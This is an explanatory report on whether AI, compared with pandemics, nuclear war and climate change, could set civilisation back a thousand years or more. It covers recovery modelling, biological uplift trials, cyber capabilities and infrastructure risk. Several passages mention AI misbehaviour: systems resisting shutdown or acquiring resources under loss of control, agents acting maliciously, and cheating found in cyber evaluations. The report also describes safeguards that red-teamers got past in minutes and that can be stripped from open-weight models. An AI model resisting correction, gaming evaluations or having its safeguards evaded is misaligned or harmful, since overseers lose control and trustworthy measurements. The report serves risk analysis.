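# Could AI set civilisation back thousands of years? A comparison with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

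## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A global catastrophic risk is a hazard that could do grave harm to people across the world. Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change are the best-known examples, and researchers have since added advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument about AI concerns human extinction. Less attention goes to the possibility that people survive but lose so much industry, knowledge and organisation that their descendants need thousands of years to regain what the world has today. Whether AI could cause such a loss, and how likely that is compared with the older hazards, depends a good deal on how the loss is defined. A disaster might kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall short of it, because the survivors could rebuild within a few generations.

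### Two readings of "set back thousands of years"

Setting civilisation back "thousands of years" can refer to how far a society falls or how long it takes to recover. In the first sense, a world that has only ploughs, water mills and hand-forged iron has gone back perhaps eight hundred years, no matter how long recovery takes. The second sense refers to the time until people regain the present level.

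Suppose a disaster leaves scattered farming communities with the tools of the year 1200 and a good stock of modern books. The books explain germs, crop breeding, steam engines and how to generate electricity, all of which took earlier people centuries to work out, partly because nobody knew what there was to find. The survivors might rebuild in a few hundred years, in which case the setback would be many centuries in depth but much shorter in duration. It is just as possible that a society would fall back little more than a century, to the machinery of 1910, and then stay at that level for two thousand years because it lacks something that the next step requires.

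Depth is easier to judge than duration, because survivors could observe it at once by comparing their tools, crops and sources of energy with those of an earlier age, while duration has to be predicted. But duration better reflects what people stand to lose, because it determines how many generations would live without modern medicine or secure food. Estimating it also requires considering what knowledge survives. A *thousand-year setback* therefore means an outcome in which humans survive but need 1,000 years or more to regain today's scientific and industrial capacity. If someone's estimate stays the same after they learn that libraries, seed stocks and trained engineers have survived, they have estimated the depth of the fall rather than the time needed to recover.

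Regaining capacity does not mean restoring the same countries, languages or machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which analyses how AI could bring about an irreversible catastrophe, likewise does not require recovery to recreate present institutions and technologies. A thousand years is the low end of "thousands". Any setback of at least three thousand years is also a setback of at least one thousand, so the longer setback cannot be more probable than the shorter one. A world that never recovers also counts.

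### Neighbouring outcomes

Writers on catastrophe use several terms close in meaning to this one, but a probability for one can be badly wrong for another.

| Outcome | Meaning | How it relates to a thousand-year setback |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Would accompany nearly every setback, but can happen without one |
| Civilisational collapse | A large, lasting loss worldwide of the industry, institutions and technology that support today's population | Part of every setback, but recovery may come much sooner than a thousand years |
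| Extinction | No humans left | Rules out a setback, which requires survivors |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | Overlaps with a setback where recovery never comes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans live on but lose for good any real say over the future | Can happen with or without a setback |

The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe comes from forecasting, where questions need precise definitions. Older usage is looser than this. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, presented the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The institute said that a disaster that killed 10 million people would qualify, that one that killed 10,000 would not, and that a precise line between them was unnecessary. A tenth of today's population is roughly 800 million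 people, about eighty times the 10 million in that example, so "global catastrophe" may refer to events of very different size in different sources.

Collapse is harder to define. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Civilizational collapse* counts a drastic fall in either population or political, economic or social complexity, provided that it covers essentially the whole world and lasts for an extended period. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to set a numerical threshold, but they separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Societies might stay at a reduced level for centuries and still be able to recover. For this distinction they draw on work by Baum and colleagues (2019) on the long-term trajectories of civilisation, which allows for catastrophes that fundamentally change civilisation's course without ending human life. A thousand-year setback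 is a long collapse in this sense, and it may or may not be permanent.

A collapse is existential if it is permanent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently reduce what that life might achieve. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. It would miss, for example, a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with no return of advanced technological civilisation. Such a collapse would also set civilisation back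 thousands of years. So would a collapse from which people recover after 3,000 years, but on these definitions it would not normally be an existential catastrophe.

The existential-risk literature passes over collapses from which civilisation could recover because the delay would be short compared with the time humanity could have left. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and a delay of a few thousand years is tiny by comparison. But a hundred or so generations would live their whole lives during that delay, and anyone who cares about them has reason to treat the outcome as important in its own right.

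Predicting a permanent collapse also requires a stronger argument than predicting a thousand-year setback. Bostrom observes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one must explain why they wouldn't. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord sketched one such explanation, a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and also ruins the environment. For a thousand-year setback, it is enough to explain why recovery would be very slow, though this still requires much more than showing that cities would burn or governments fall. Judging how much destruction such a setback would take requires evidence on recovery. A long setback could also result from what Bostrom calls *recurrent collapse*, in which the same cause strikes each time people rebuild to a certain level. If that level is below today's, the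 repeated collapses could add up to a setback of any length.

Permanent disempowerment does not belong on a scale of destruction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency as separate aspects of a future, and people could lose agency while keeping the other two. They might hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until they had no workable way to take the decisions back. Hospitals and factories might then run better than ever. This would be a disaster for human freedom but not a setback in the sense used here. Disempowerment could also coincide with a setback, if AI systems kept advanced industry for themselves and left people to farm by hand. Whether that counts as a setback depends on whether "capacity" means what exists on Earth or what people can do for themselves. The second meaning fits better here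 because the question is about human civilisation.

### AI agents, misuse and loss of control

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps. It chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, examines the result and continues without a person approving each step. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. Sienicki and Sienicki use autonomy to describe how a system is engineered and deployed, without implying anything about consciousness, and they distinguish the freedom people grant a system from how reliably it performs. Agents make the question more pressing because they turn instructions into long chains of action, with fewer points at which a person might notice something going wrong. In September 2026 AI researchers said publicly that the chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade was above zero,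 according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The article also cited recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. But it noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, so the question is mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as developing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The system may work exactly as its developers intended, and it may need very little autonomy, since a person sets the goal and carries out many of the steps.

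*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and users, who cannot correct or stop them in time. This can happen without hostility. A system with a badly specified objective might acquire resources or resist shutdown because doing so helped it complete its task.

Real events may mix the two. Sienicki and Sienicki add organisational failure and competitive pressure as causes, and either could weaken the safeguards against the first two.

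### Probabilities, dates and conditions

Civilisation has never been set back thousands of years, so the probability of such a setback is a degree of belief rather than a frequency calculated from past cases. Bostrom describes it as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should hold on the available evidence. The probability also needs a date, because "five per cent by 2100" and "five per cent by 2036" describe very different levels of danger. A warning about the next decade has to be adjusted before it can be compared with a forecast for the century.

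For a thousand-year setback, the date has to apply to the start of the disaster, because nobody could confirm before 3090 that a collapse in 2090 had set civilisation back that far. Greaves raises a similar difficulty about permanence, which is that people living just after a seemingly permanent totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. She leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the expected value of the future, judged on the evidence at the time. By that definition, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown still counts, because so small a chance does little to improve the prospects. Survivors of a collapse could likewise only estimate how long recovery would take.

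A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. We can imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the years up to 2100, a number invented for illustration.

- In 950 of them, no global catastrophe occurs.
- In 35, a global catastrophe occurs and the survivors regain today's level in less than a thousand years.
- In 5, a global catastrophe occurs and recovery takes a thousand years or more.
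- In 10, a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Given* such a catastrophe, the probability of a thousand-year setback is 5 in 50, or 10%. Multiplying the two gives the overall probability of a setback, 0.5%. In general:

P(setback) = P(global catastrophe) × P(setback, given global catastrophe) + P(setback without global catastrophe)

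The last term is zero in the example but need not be in reality. A long decline could wear down industry and population without killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year period. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk in the same way, and they insist that anyone who leaves out the part without a catastrophe must openly assume that its probability is zero.

Forecasters have mostly asked about the two ends of this range. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and about extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. No major forecasting exercise appears to have asked whether recovery would take a thousand years. Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes the worst kind of catastrophe,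 are even less helpful because people define the term differently. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

A thousand-year setback falls between the tournament's two outcomes, global catastrophe and extinction, in severity. Almost every such setback would pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and almost none would count as extinction. One exception would be a group of 4,000 survivors whose descendants rebuilt after ten millennia, which the tournament would count as extinction and this report would count as a setback. If every setback begins with a global catastrophe, the probability of a setback is at most the probability of a global catastrophe minus the probability of extinction. In the invented example, that limit is 4%.

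A setback falls between a global catastrophe and extinction in severity, but it can be less likely than either. In the example, it is half as likely as extinction, because most catastrophes that people survive allow recovery within a thousand years. Using the 5% figure for a global catastrophe as the probability of a setback would overstate that probability by a factor of ten.

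## How much destruction would set civilisation back thousands of years

The number of people a disaster kills is a poor guide to how long recovery would take. If a disease killed half the world's population and left every power station and library intact, the survivors would have twice as much farmland and machinery per person as before. A disaster that killed fewer people but stopped industry everywhere could set civilisation back much further. An industrial society needs people, machinery, power, farms that produce a surplus, practical knowledge, and institutions that let strangers work together. Survivors could replace some of these within years, but others might take many generations.

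Much of the detailed work on this question comes from Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied it half-time for about a year. She wrote an essay on whether a collapse would lead to extinction within a generation, and a draft on how long survivors would take to regain modern technology. She stopped working on the draft in April 2020 and published it unfinished more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

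### What survivors could rebuild from

The human population can recover from a very low level, but slowly. Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth is 100 to 1,000 people. If the population grew by 1% a year, 800,000 survivors would need almost 800 years to reach two billion, roughly the world population of the 1920s. At 2% a year, they would need about 400 years. Nobody knows how many people are needed to sustain today's level of technology, but it takes a great many specialists.

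Machinery would soon stop running but would stay useful for a long time. Survivors could melt down scrap instead of smelting ore, and they could copy parts that took earlier engineers generations to perfect. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor with one salvaged lead screw could cut many more. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Computer chips would be much harder to reproduce, because only a few places make them. Salvage has a time limit, since stored petrol spoils after about five years and reinforced concrete lasts hundreds of years.

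Food production determines how many people survive the first decade. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to three billion people if they farmed well without industrial inputs and ate mostly plants. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, so the skill is common. She expects agriculture to return within years if the climate is suitable. With crop rotation, manure and simple machines, one farm worker could then support five other people, about the level Britain reached in its agricultural revolution.

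Books would preserve much of the knowledge. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. By Rodriguez's count, about 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. But a book on surgery or steelmaking leaves out much of what practitioners learn by doing the work, and that knowledge would be lost when the last people who had it died.

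Institutions are the hardest to assess. Courts, property rights and the habit of testing ideas by experiment all speed up growth, and Rodriguez argues that institutions like these often outlast machines. Modern Western governments, for example, still resemble early Roman ones in some ways. But a disaster might leave people less willing to trust strangers, and there is no comparable case from which to measure that effect.

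### Rodriguez's three cases

In her essay on extinction, Rodriguez works through three disasters of increasing severity.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Initial deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Infrastructure | Intact | Major damage | Extensive damage |
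| Climate | Unchanged | Severe cooling for up to ten years | Severe cooling for up to ten years |
| Survivors after famine, fighting and other shocks | 10–100 million, if civilisation collapses | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of thousands |
| Extinction within a generation | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in Case 1. By collapse she means nearly all the world's critical systems, from industrial farming to effective government, failing together for more than six months. If that did happen, stored goods would support billions of people for a year at most, and she expects violent competition would kill most of those who survived the disease.

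One commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food, so survivors could keep just the better half of the farms and power stations running. The commenter also pointed out that food production per person did not break down after the Black Death. Another replied that workers might stay at home if a disease were killing half the population, which would stop industry even with the machines intact. The disagreement is mostly about whether enough people would go to work.

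In Case 2, the machines are gone too. Rodriguez assumes that the war destroys 55% of stored supplies and that nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, is mild enough in parts of the Southern Hemisphere for people there to farm and fish. So little is known that her range for the number of survivors spans three orders of magnitude.

With only 800,000 people left in Case 3, supplies would spoil before anyone could use them up. The danger is that small, scattered groups die out one by one. Rodriguez imagines 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance is 99%, that rises to 45%. A cause that struck every group at once would raise both figures. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without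 damage to infrastructure or the climate.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a fourth case, in which the damage to the climate lasts for thousands of years. She had considered this case only after publishing the essay.

### Recovering eventually and recovering within a thousand years

The three cases concern survival over about a generation. On recovery, 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* summarises Rodriguez's view as a 90–97% chance that humanity would recover "eventually" from a nuclear disaster that killed 90–99.99% of people. A recovery that took 30,000 years would count as a success, so the estimate is not strong evidence against a thousand-year setback.

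In Rodriguez's draft, the speed of recovery has little effect on the estimated chance that civilisation recovers. She compares the time survivors would need with the yearly chance that a natural event wipes out humanity, which she takes to be 1 in 870,000. At that rate, even a recovery lasting 33,000 years would have about a 97% chance of being completed.

To estimate how long recovery would take, Rodriguez assumes, pessimistically, that survivors fall all the way back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly, because several regions took it up independently once the climate settled after the last glacial period. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry has arisen only once. Some scholars think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. From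 this single case, Rodriguez guesses that industry would arise 10,000 years after farming on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much faster this would happen for people who inherited the remains of a modern world.

| What survivors inherit | Effect on speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover goods, combined | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
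| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All together | About 3–90 times |

Dividing the two averages by the combined factor gives her results of 100 to 3,700 years under the optimistic assumption about Britain and 1,000 to 33,000 years under the pessimistic one. Only the pessimistic range lies entirely at or above 1,000 years.

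These ranges depend heavily on the factor for institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined factor falls to between about 0.5 and 9, and the optimistic range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. On her figures, then, survivors of such a fall would recover within a thousand years only if habits and institutions lasted through a period of hunting and gathering. The ranges are also too narrow, because she divides a single average by the factors and leaves out the wide spread around it.

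Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates recovery time by adding up how long each step took in the past. Going from foraging to established farming took around 2,000 years, from there to a complex preindustrial state about 2,500, and from a preindustrial state to a modern economy about 500. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a favourable climate. At this pace, a society that fell only to the level of medieval England could recover well within a thousand years, but one that also lost farming would need several thousand.

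Several readers of Rodriguez's draft thought that recovery would be much faster. One estimated about 200 years even from hunting and gathering, since survivors would already know what to invent and would have broken machines to copy. Recent history gives some support for this, since Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years. But China could draw on the technology and experience of countries that had already industrialised, and Jehn thinks survivors of a worldwide collapse would lack that help. If even one industrial country survived in working order, recovery at the pace of countries that industrialised later would be more realistic than at the pace of the first. Otherwise, survivors would have to learn from books and ruins instead of living engineers.

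### Three historical collapses

The Black Death of the fourteenth century is the closest match to Case 1. It killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, according to the estimates Rodriguez gives, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. Farms, tools and governments mostly survived. Some historians think the survivors became much richer, although Gregory Clark finds that the gains faded within a century. The example is encouraging partly because medieval Europe relied on few complex systems. Most people grew their own food or lived close to those who did, and no town depended on a power grid.

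Around 1200 BC, at the end of the Late Bronze Age, palace states across the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. Roman's *Theories and Models* notes that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter counts a loss of complexity as a collapse only if it is rapid, and this one was. Greece lost its writing system and had none for about 400 years, until it adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, a trading people who had kept theirs. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no neighbouring society from which to relearn writing.

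The fall of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century led to longer losses. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people at its height to some tens of thousands, and no city in western Europe reached a million again until London did around 1800. According to Rodriguez, builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, more than 1,300 years later, although the Pantheon was still standing and could be studied. Yet medieval Europeans had better ploughs and ships than the Romans long before then. Recovery took a few centuries or well over a thousand years, depending on the measure. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved much of the ancient learning.

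Jehn also reports a study of prehistoric populations by Riris and colleagues (2024), which used radiocarbon dates from many regions to trace population over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster, which is a little worrying because our civilisation has been through hardly any.

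*How Worlds Collapse*, a volume of case studies, argues that many of the mechanisms behind collapse have stayed the same throughout history, which is a reason to study how societies fail. The cases are less useful for estimating how long recovery would take. The people in them could borrow from neighbours and depended little on distant suppliers, which biases the comparison towards optimism, but they also had no printed textbooks or germ theory, which biases it towards pessimism.

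### Reasons that recovery might be slow or fail

The most common argument for a slow recovery is that people have already burned the coal and oil that were easy to extract, so survivors would have to industrialise with what is left. *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* suggests that high technology may depend on fossil fuels. It dates the start of the fossil-fuel era to 1712, when the first commercial steam engine used coal to pump water out of coal mines.

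Rodriguez replies that a good deal of coal is left. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could reach this coal without advanced equipment and could supplement it with charcoal. Metals may be easier to get than before, since earlier generations have already refined them. This is a good answer to the claim that industry would be impossible, but it leaves open how expensive energy would be. If energy cost too much, production might grow no faster than population. Each improvement would then feed more people without freeing many of them from farm work, and a society could remain that way for a very long time.

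A damaged climate could do more harm, and is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing her draft. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and she notes that temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests, more optimistically, that after 10,000 years or more the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air and forests would have regrown. But survivors who had to wait that long would already have suffered a thousand-year setback.

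Skills can also vanish while people still need them. People on the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations and could not leave. Small populations are especially at risk because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group has few pupils who surpass them. Modern societies have far more books to preserve skills than the islanders or the Romans did, but books only help if some people still read and have enough spare food to spend time experimenting.

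Finally, people who rebuilt industry would also be able to destroy it again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* predicts that the first rebuilding would have coal but later ones probably wouldn't have useful fossil fuels, and that reserves of phosphorus, which farmers need for fertiliser, would run out around the second or third. However, it also notes that people who knew what had happened to their ancestors might handle dangerous technology more carefully.

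### A model of recovery in stages

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* describes the future as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from each to any other. The full model extends to the settlement of other stars, but a simplified version with three stages is enough to study a thousand-year setback.

- *Survival*: people struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after the disaster.
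- *Preindustrial*: they live in stable societies without the technology of the first industrial revolution.
- *Industrial*: they build up from early industry to today's capacity, and at some point regain weapons that could cause another collapse.

Suppose that nobody goes extinct and that the stages last 50, 500 and 200 years. These numbers are invented. One uninterrupted recovery then takes 750 years. Suppose also that one attempt in three ends in a new collapse just before people reach today's level, and sends them back to the survival stage. If *T* is the expected recovery time, then:

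T = 750 + (1/3) × T

so *T* is 1,125 years. The average is above a thousand years, yet a thousand-year setback is still the less likely result. Two times in three, people recover in 750 years, and one time in three they need at least 1,500. The probability of a setback, given this disaster, is one in three.

The effect of depletion depends on when it begins to slow recovery. If each new attempt had a preindustrial stage 500 years longer than the last, the expected time would rise to 1,500 years, but the probability of a setback would stay at one in three because the first attempt would be as fast as before. If scarce fuel instead lengthened the first preindustrial stage from 500 years to 800, even an uninterrupted recovery would take 1,050 years, so every recovery would count as a setback. A modest change in one assumption can therefore completely change an estimate near the threshold for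 a setback. The length of the preindustrial stage is the first assumption to vary in such a model, since so little evidence bears on it.

### What a hazard must do

A hazard is a serious candidate for causing a thousand-year setback if it meets three conditions.

1. **It reaches the whole world.** An industrial country that keeps working could supply machines and teachers to everyone else. King, in an abstract that *Resilience* reproduces, describes "nodes of persisting complexity", places that might keep part of their technology through a global collapse, and includes New Zealand on a shortlist. Rodriguez also rates Australia highly because it exports both food and energy. A scenario should explain what happens to such countries, including whether they could manage for long without imported parts.

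2. **It destroys industry as well as people.** Deaths alone leave survivors with more equipment than they can use. The loss has to include power, the supply chains behind complex goods, and enough skilled people that nobody can restart them within a generation. A forecast based only on a death toll leaves this condition untested.

3. **The damage lasts or happens again.** A ruined climate or a repeated war could hold people back for many centuries, as could an AI system that actively prevented them from rebuilding. The condition matters most where survivors keep farming and books. If they lost agriculture too, Jehn's historical pace would put recovery thousands of years away even without further damage.

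## Disasters caused by how people use AI: disease, infrastructure and war

Deliberately causing a disaster with the help of AI takes a series of steps, any of which can fail. Even if every step succeeds, the damage has to meet the three conditions for a thousand-year setback. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. Evidence that a model can break into computers, for example, does not show how long a city could manage without water.

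Suppose an attack takes six steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one after completing those before it. The chance of completing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If AI made one step certain, the overall chance would only double. If AI raised the chance at every step to 80%, the overall chance would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. These numbers are invented, but modest help with every step can matter more than complete help with one. However, if one step still had a 1% chance of success with AI, no amount of help with the others could raise the overall chance above 1%.

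### An engineered pandemic

To start a pandemic deliberately, someone must want to do it, choose or design a pathogen, produce it and release it. The disease must then spread faster than health services can respond.

AI probably does little to make people want to kill on that scale, and its main effect would be to help more of those who already want to. Until now, mostly trained scientists have been able to make a dangerous virus, and very few of them want a pandemic. If AI gave millions of others the same ability, more people would have both the wish and the ability to cause one. Much of the research therefore measures uplift for novices, meaning how much more untrained people can do with AI than without it.

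The best evidence on the design step comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models scored up to 60% higher than scientists with doctorates on open-ended questions about biology and chemistry. The models could also find genetic sequences in online databases, but they struggled to assemble the pieces into a complete design. Some more specialised models, trained on biological data, raise a separate problem because anyone can download them. In October 2026 AISI found that removing hazardous data before training was an effective safeguard for such models, although further training might undo it.

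The strongest evidence concerns production. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

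| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast beforehand for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Subject specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) forecast that AI would more than double the success rate, but they were wrong about both groups.

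With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks, though they had not planned to do so. This analysis suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

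The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense because the work depends on seeing how an experienced person handles cells. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also describes lack of skill, rather than lack of knowledge, as the main obstacle for many untrained people.

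The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But the models date from mid-2025, and the participants were still learning to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Other tests show larger effects, mostly on written work. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using the internet alone. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group succeeded, this would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. AISI also says that novices in its own studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.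 In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture. AISI has published few details of its laboratory studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

People with more training may be the greater concern, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its later model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though the first of these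 findings is unfavourable to the company.

Anyone estimating the risk today has to weigh the trial's result against these later findings. The trial gives good reason to doubt that high scores on written tests lead to finished laboratory work, but both the models and people's experience with them have changed since then, so it is weak evidence that AI still gives little help. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and including people with some training would be the most informative next step. If many more participants completed the core tasks with AI than without, an estimate close to the 2025 result would have been too low.

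Safeguards make misuse harder, but AISI has found a way around them in every system it has tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer prohibited biological questions, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This progress applies only to models that a company runs on its own computers. People can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

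AI has less influence once a pathogen has been released. The spread of a disease depends on its biology and on how people behave, and governments can use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Simple physical defences could matter as much. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers three kinds of pathogen: one that spreads quickly between people, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment and also threatens animals and plants. It assesses respirators, air cleaning, detection networks and safe zones, especially for protecting the workers who keep essential services running. If those workers can keep working, industry may continue even through a pandemic that kills a great many people.

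A disease also leaves machines intact, so it could destroy industry only by killing the people who run it. To take an invented figure, suppose 20,000 people in the world can carry out the hardest stages of making computer chips. A disease that killed half of humanity would leave about 10,000 of them, enough to train others. One that killed 99.99% would leave two, who might be on different continents. A pandemic could therefore far exceed the forecasters' 10% threshold for a global catastrophe and still leave enough specialists to rebuild.

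The main objection to the disease route is that outbreaks end and leave the survivors with a world that still works. An attacker might overcome this by releasing several pathogens or attacking again during the recovery. A pathogen that stayed in the environment and attacked crops could also do more lasting damage than an ordinary pandemic. The laboratory trials give no evidence that anyone could make such a pathogen with current AI, since the participants mostly failed to make a harmless virus in a laboratory provided for them. Disease could still set civilisation back thousands of years, but this is much less likely than a severe pandemic.

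### Attacks on power and other infrastructure

Electricity is the most important target because almost everything else depends on it. An attacker would have to break into power companies' networks, reach the systems that control equipment, cause damage in many countries at once and prevent repairs for a long time.

AI has improved fastest at the early steps of a cyberattack. AISI reports that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete at least one task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. Long attacks were still difficult then. In a nine-stage exercise, models made progress on the easiest of the first three stages but seldom managed the other two.

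That limit did not last long. AISI's later tests include a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. In spring 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. It also found that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling faster than before. By mid-2026, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that restricts its best model may therefore delay attackers by less than a year.

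The scores may overstate or understate what models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success may not always mean that a model carried out the attack the test was meant to measure. AISI also found that giving models more computing power changed what they could do, so tests with a tight limit on computing power may make them look weaker than they are.

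In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, this level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The rating is strong evidence that the model can break into computer systems, but weaker evidence of what it could do to a power grid, which has heavy machinery, local engineers and manual switches that a simulated computer network lacks.

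In December 2015 attackers broke into the computer systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, in most places within hours. To cause a long blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is hard to replace, or regain access after each repair.

Infrastructure could also fail without an attack. Companies might give AI systems increasing control over power, water and transport because AI runs these services more cheaply than people do. As experienced staff retired, fewer people would know how to operate the equipment by hand. A fault in a widely used system could then disrupt services in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security program disabled roughly 8.5 million computers around the world, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.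 That failure did not involve AI, but a shared AI system could fail in the same way.

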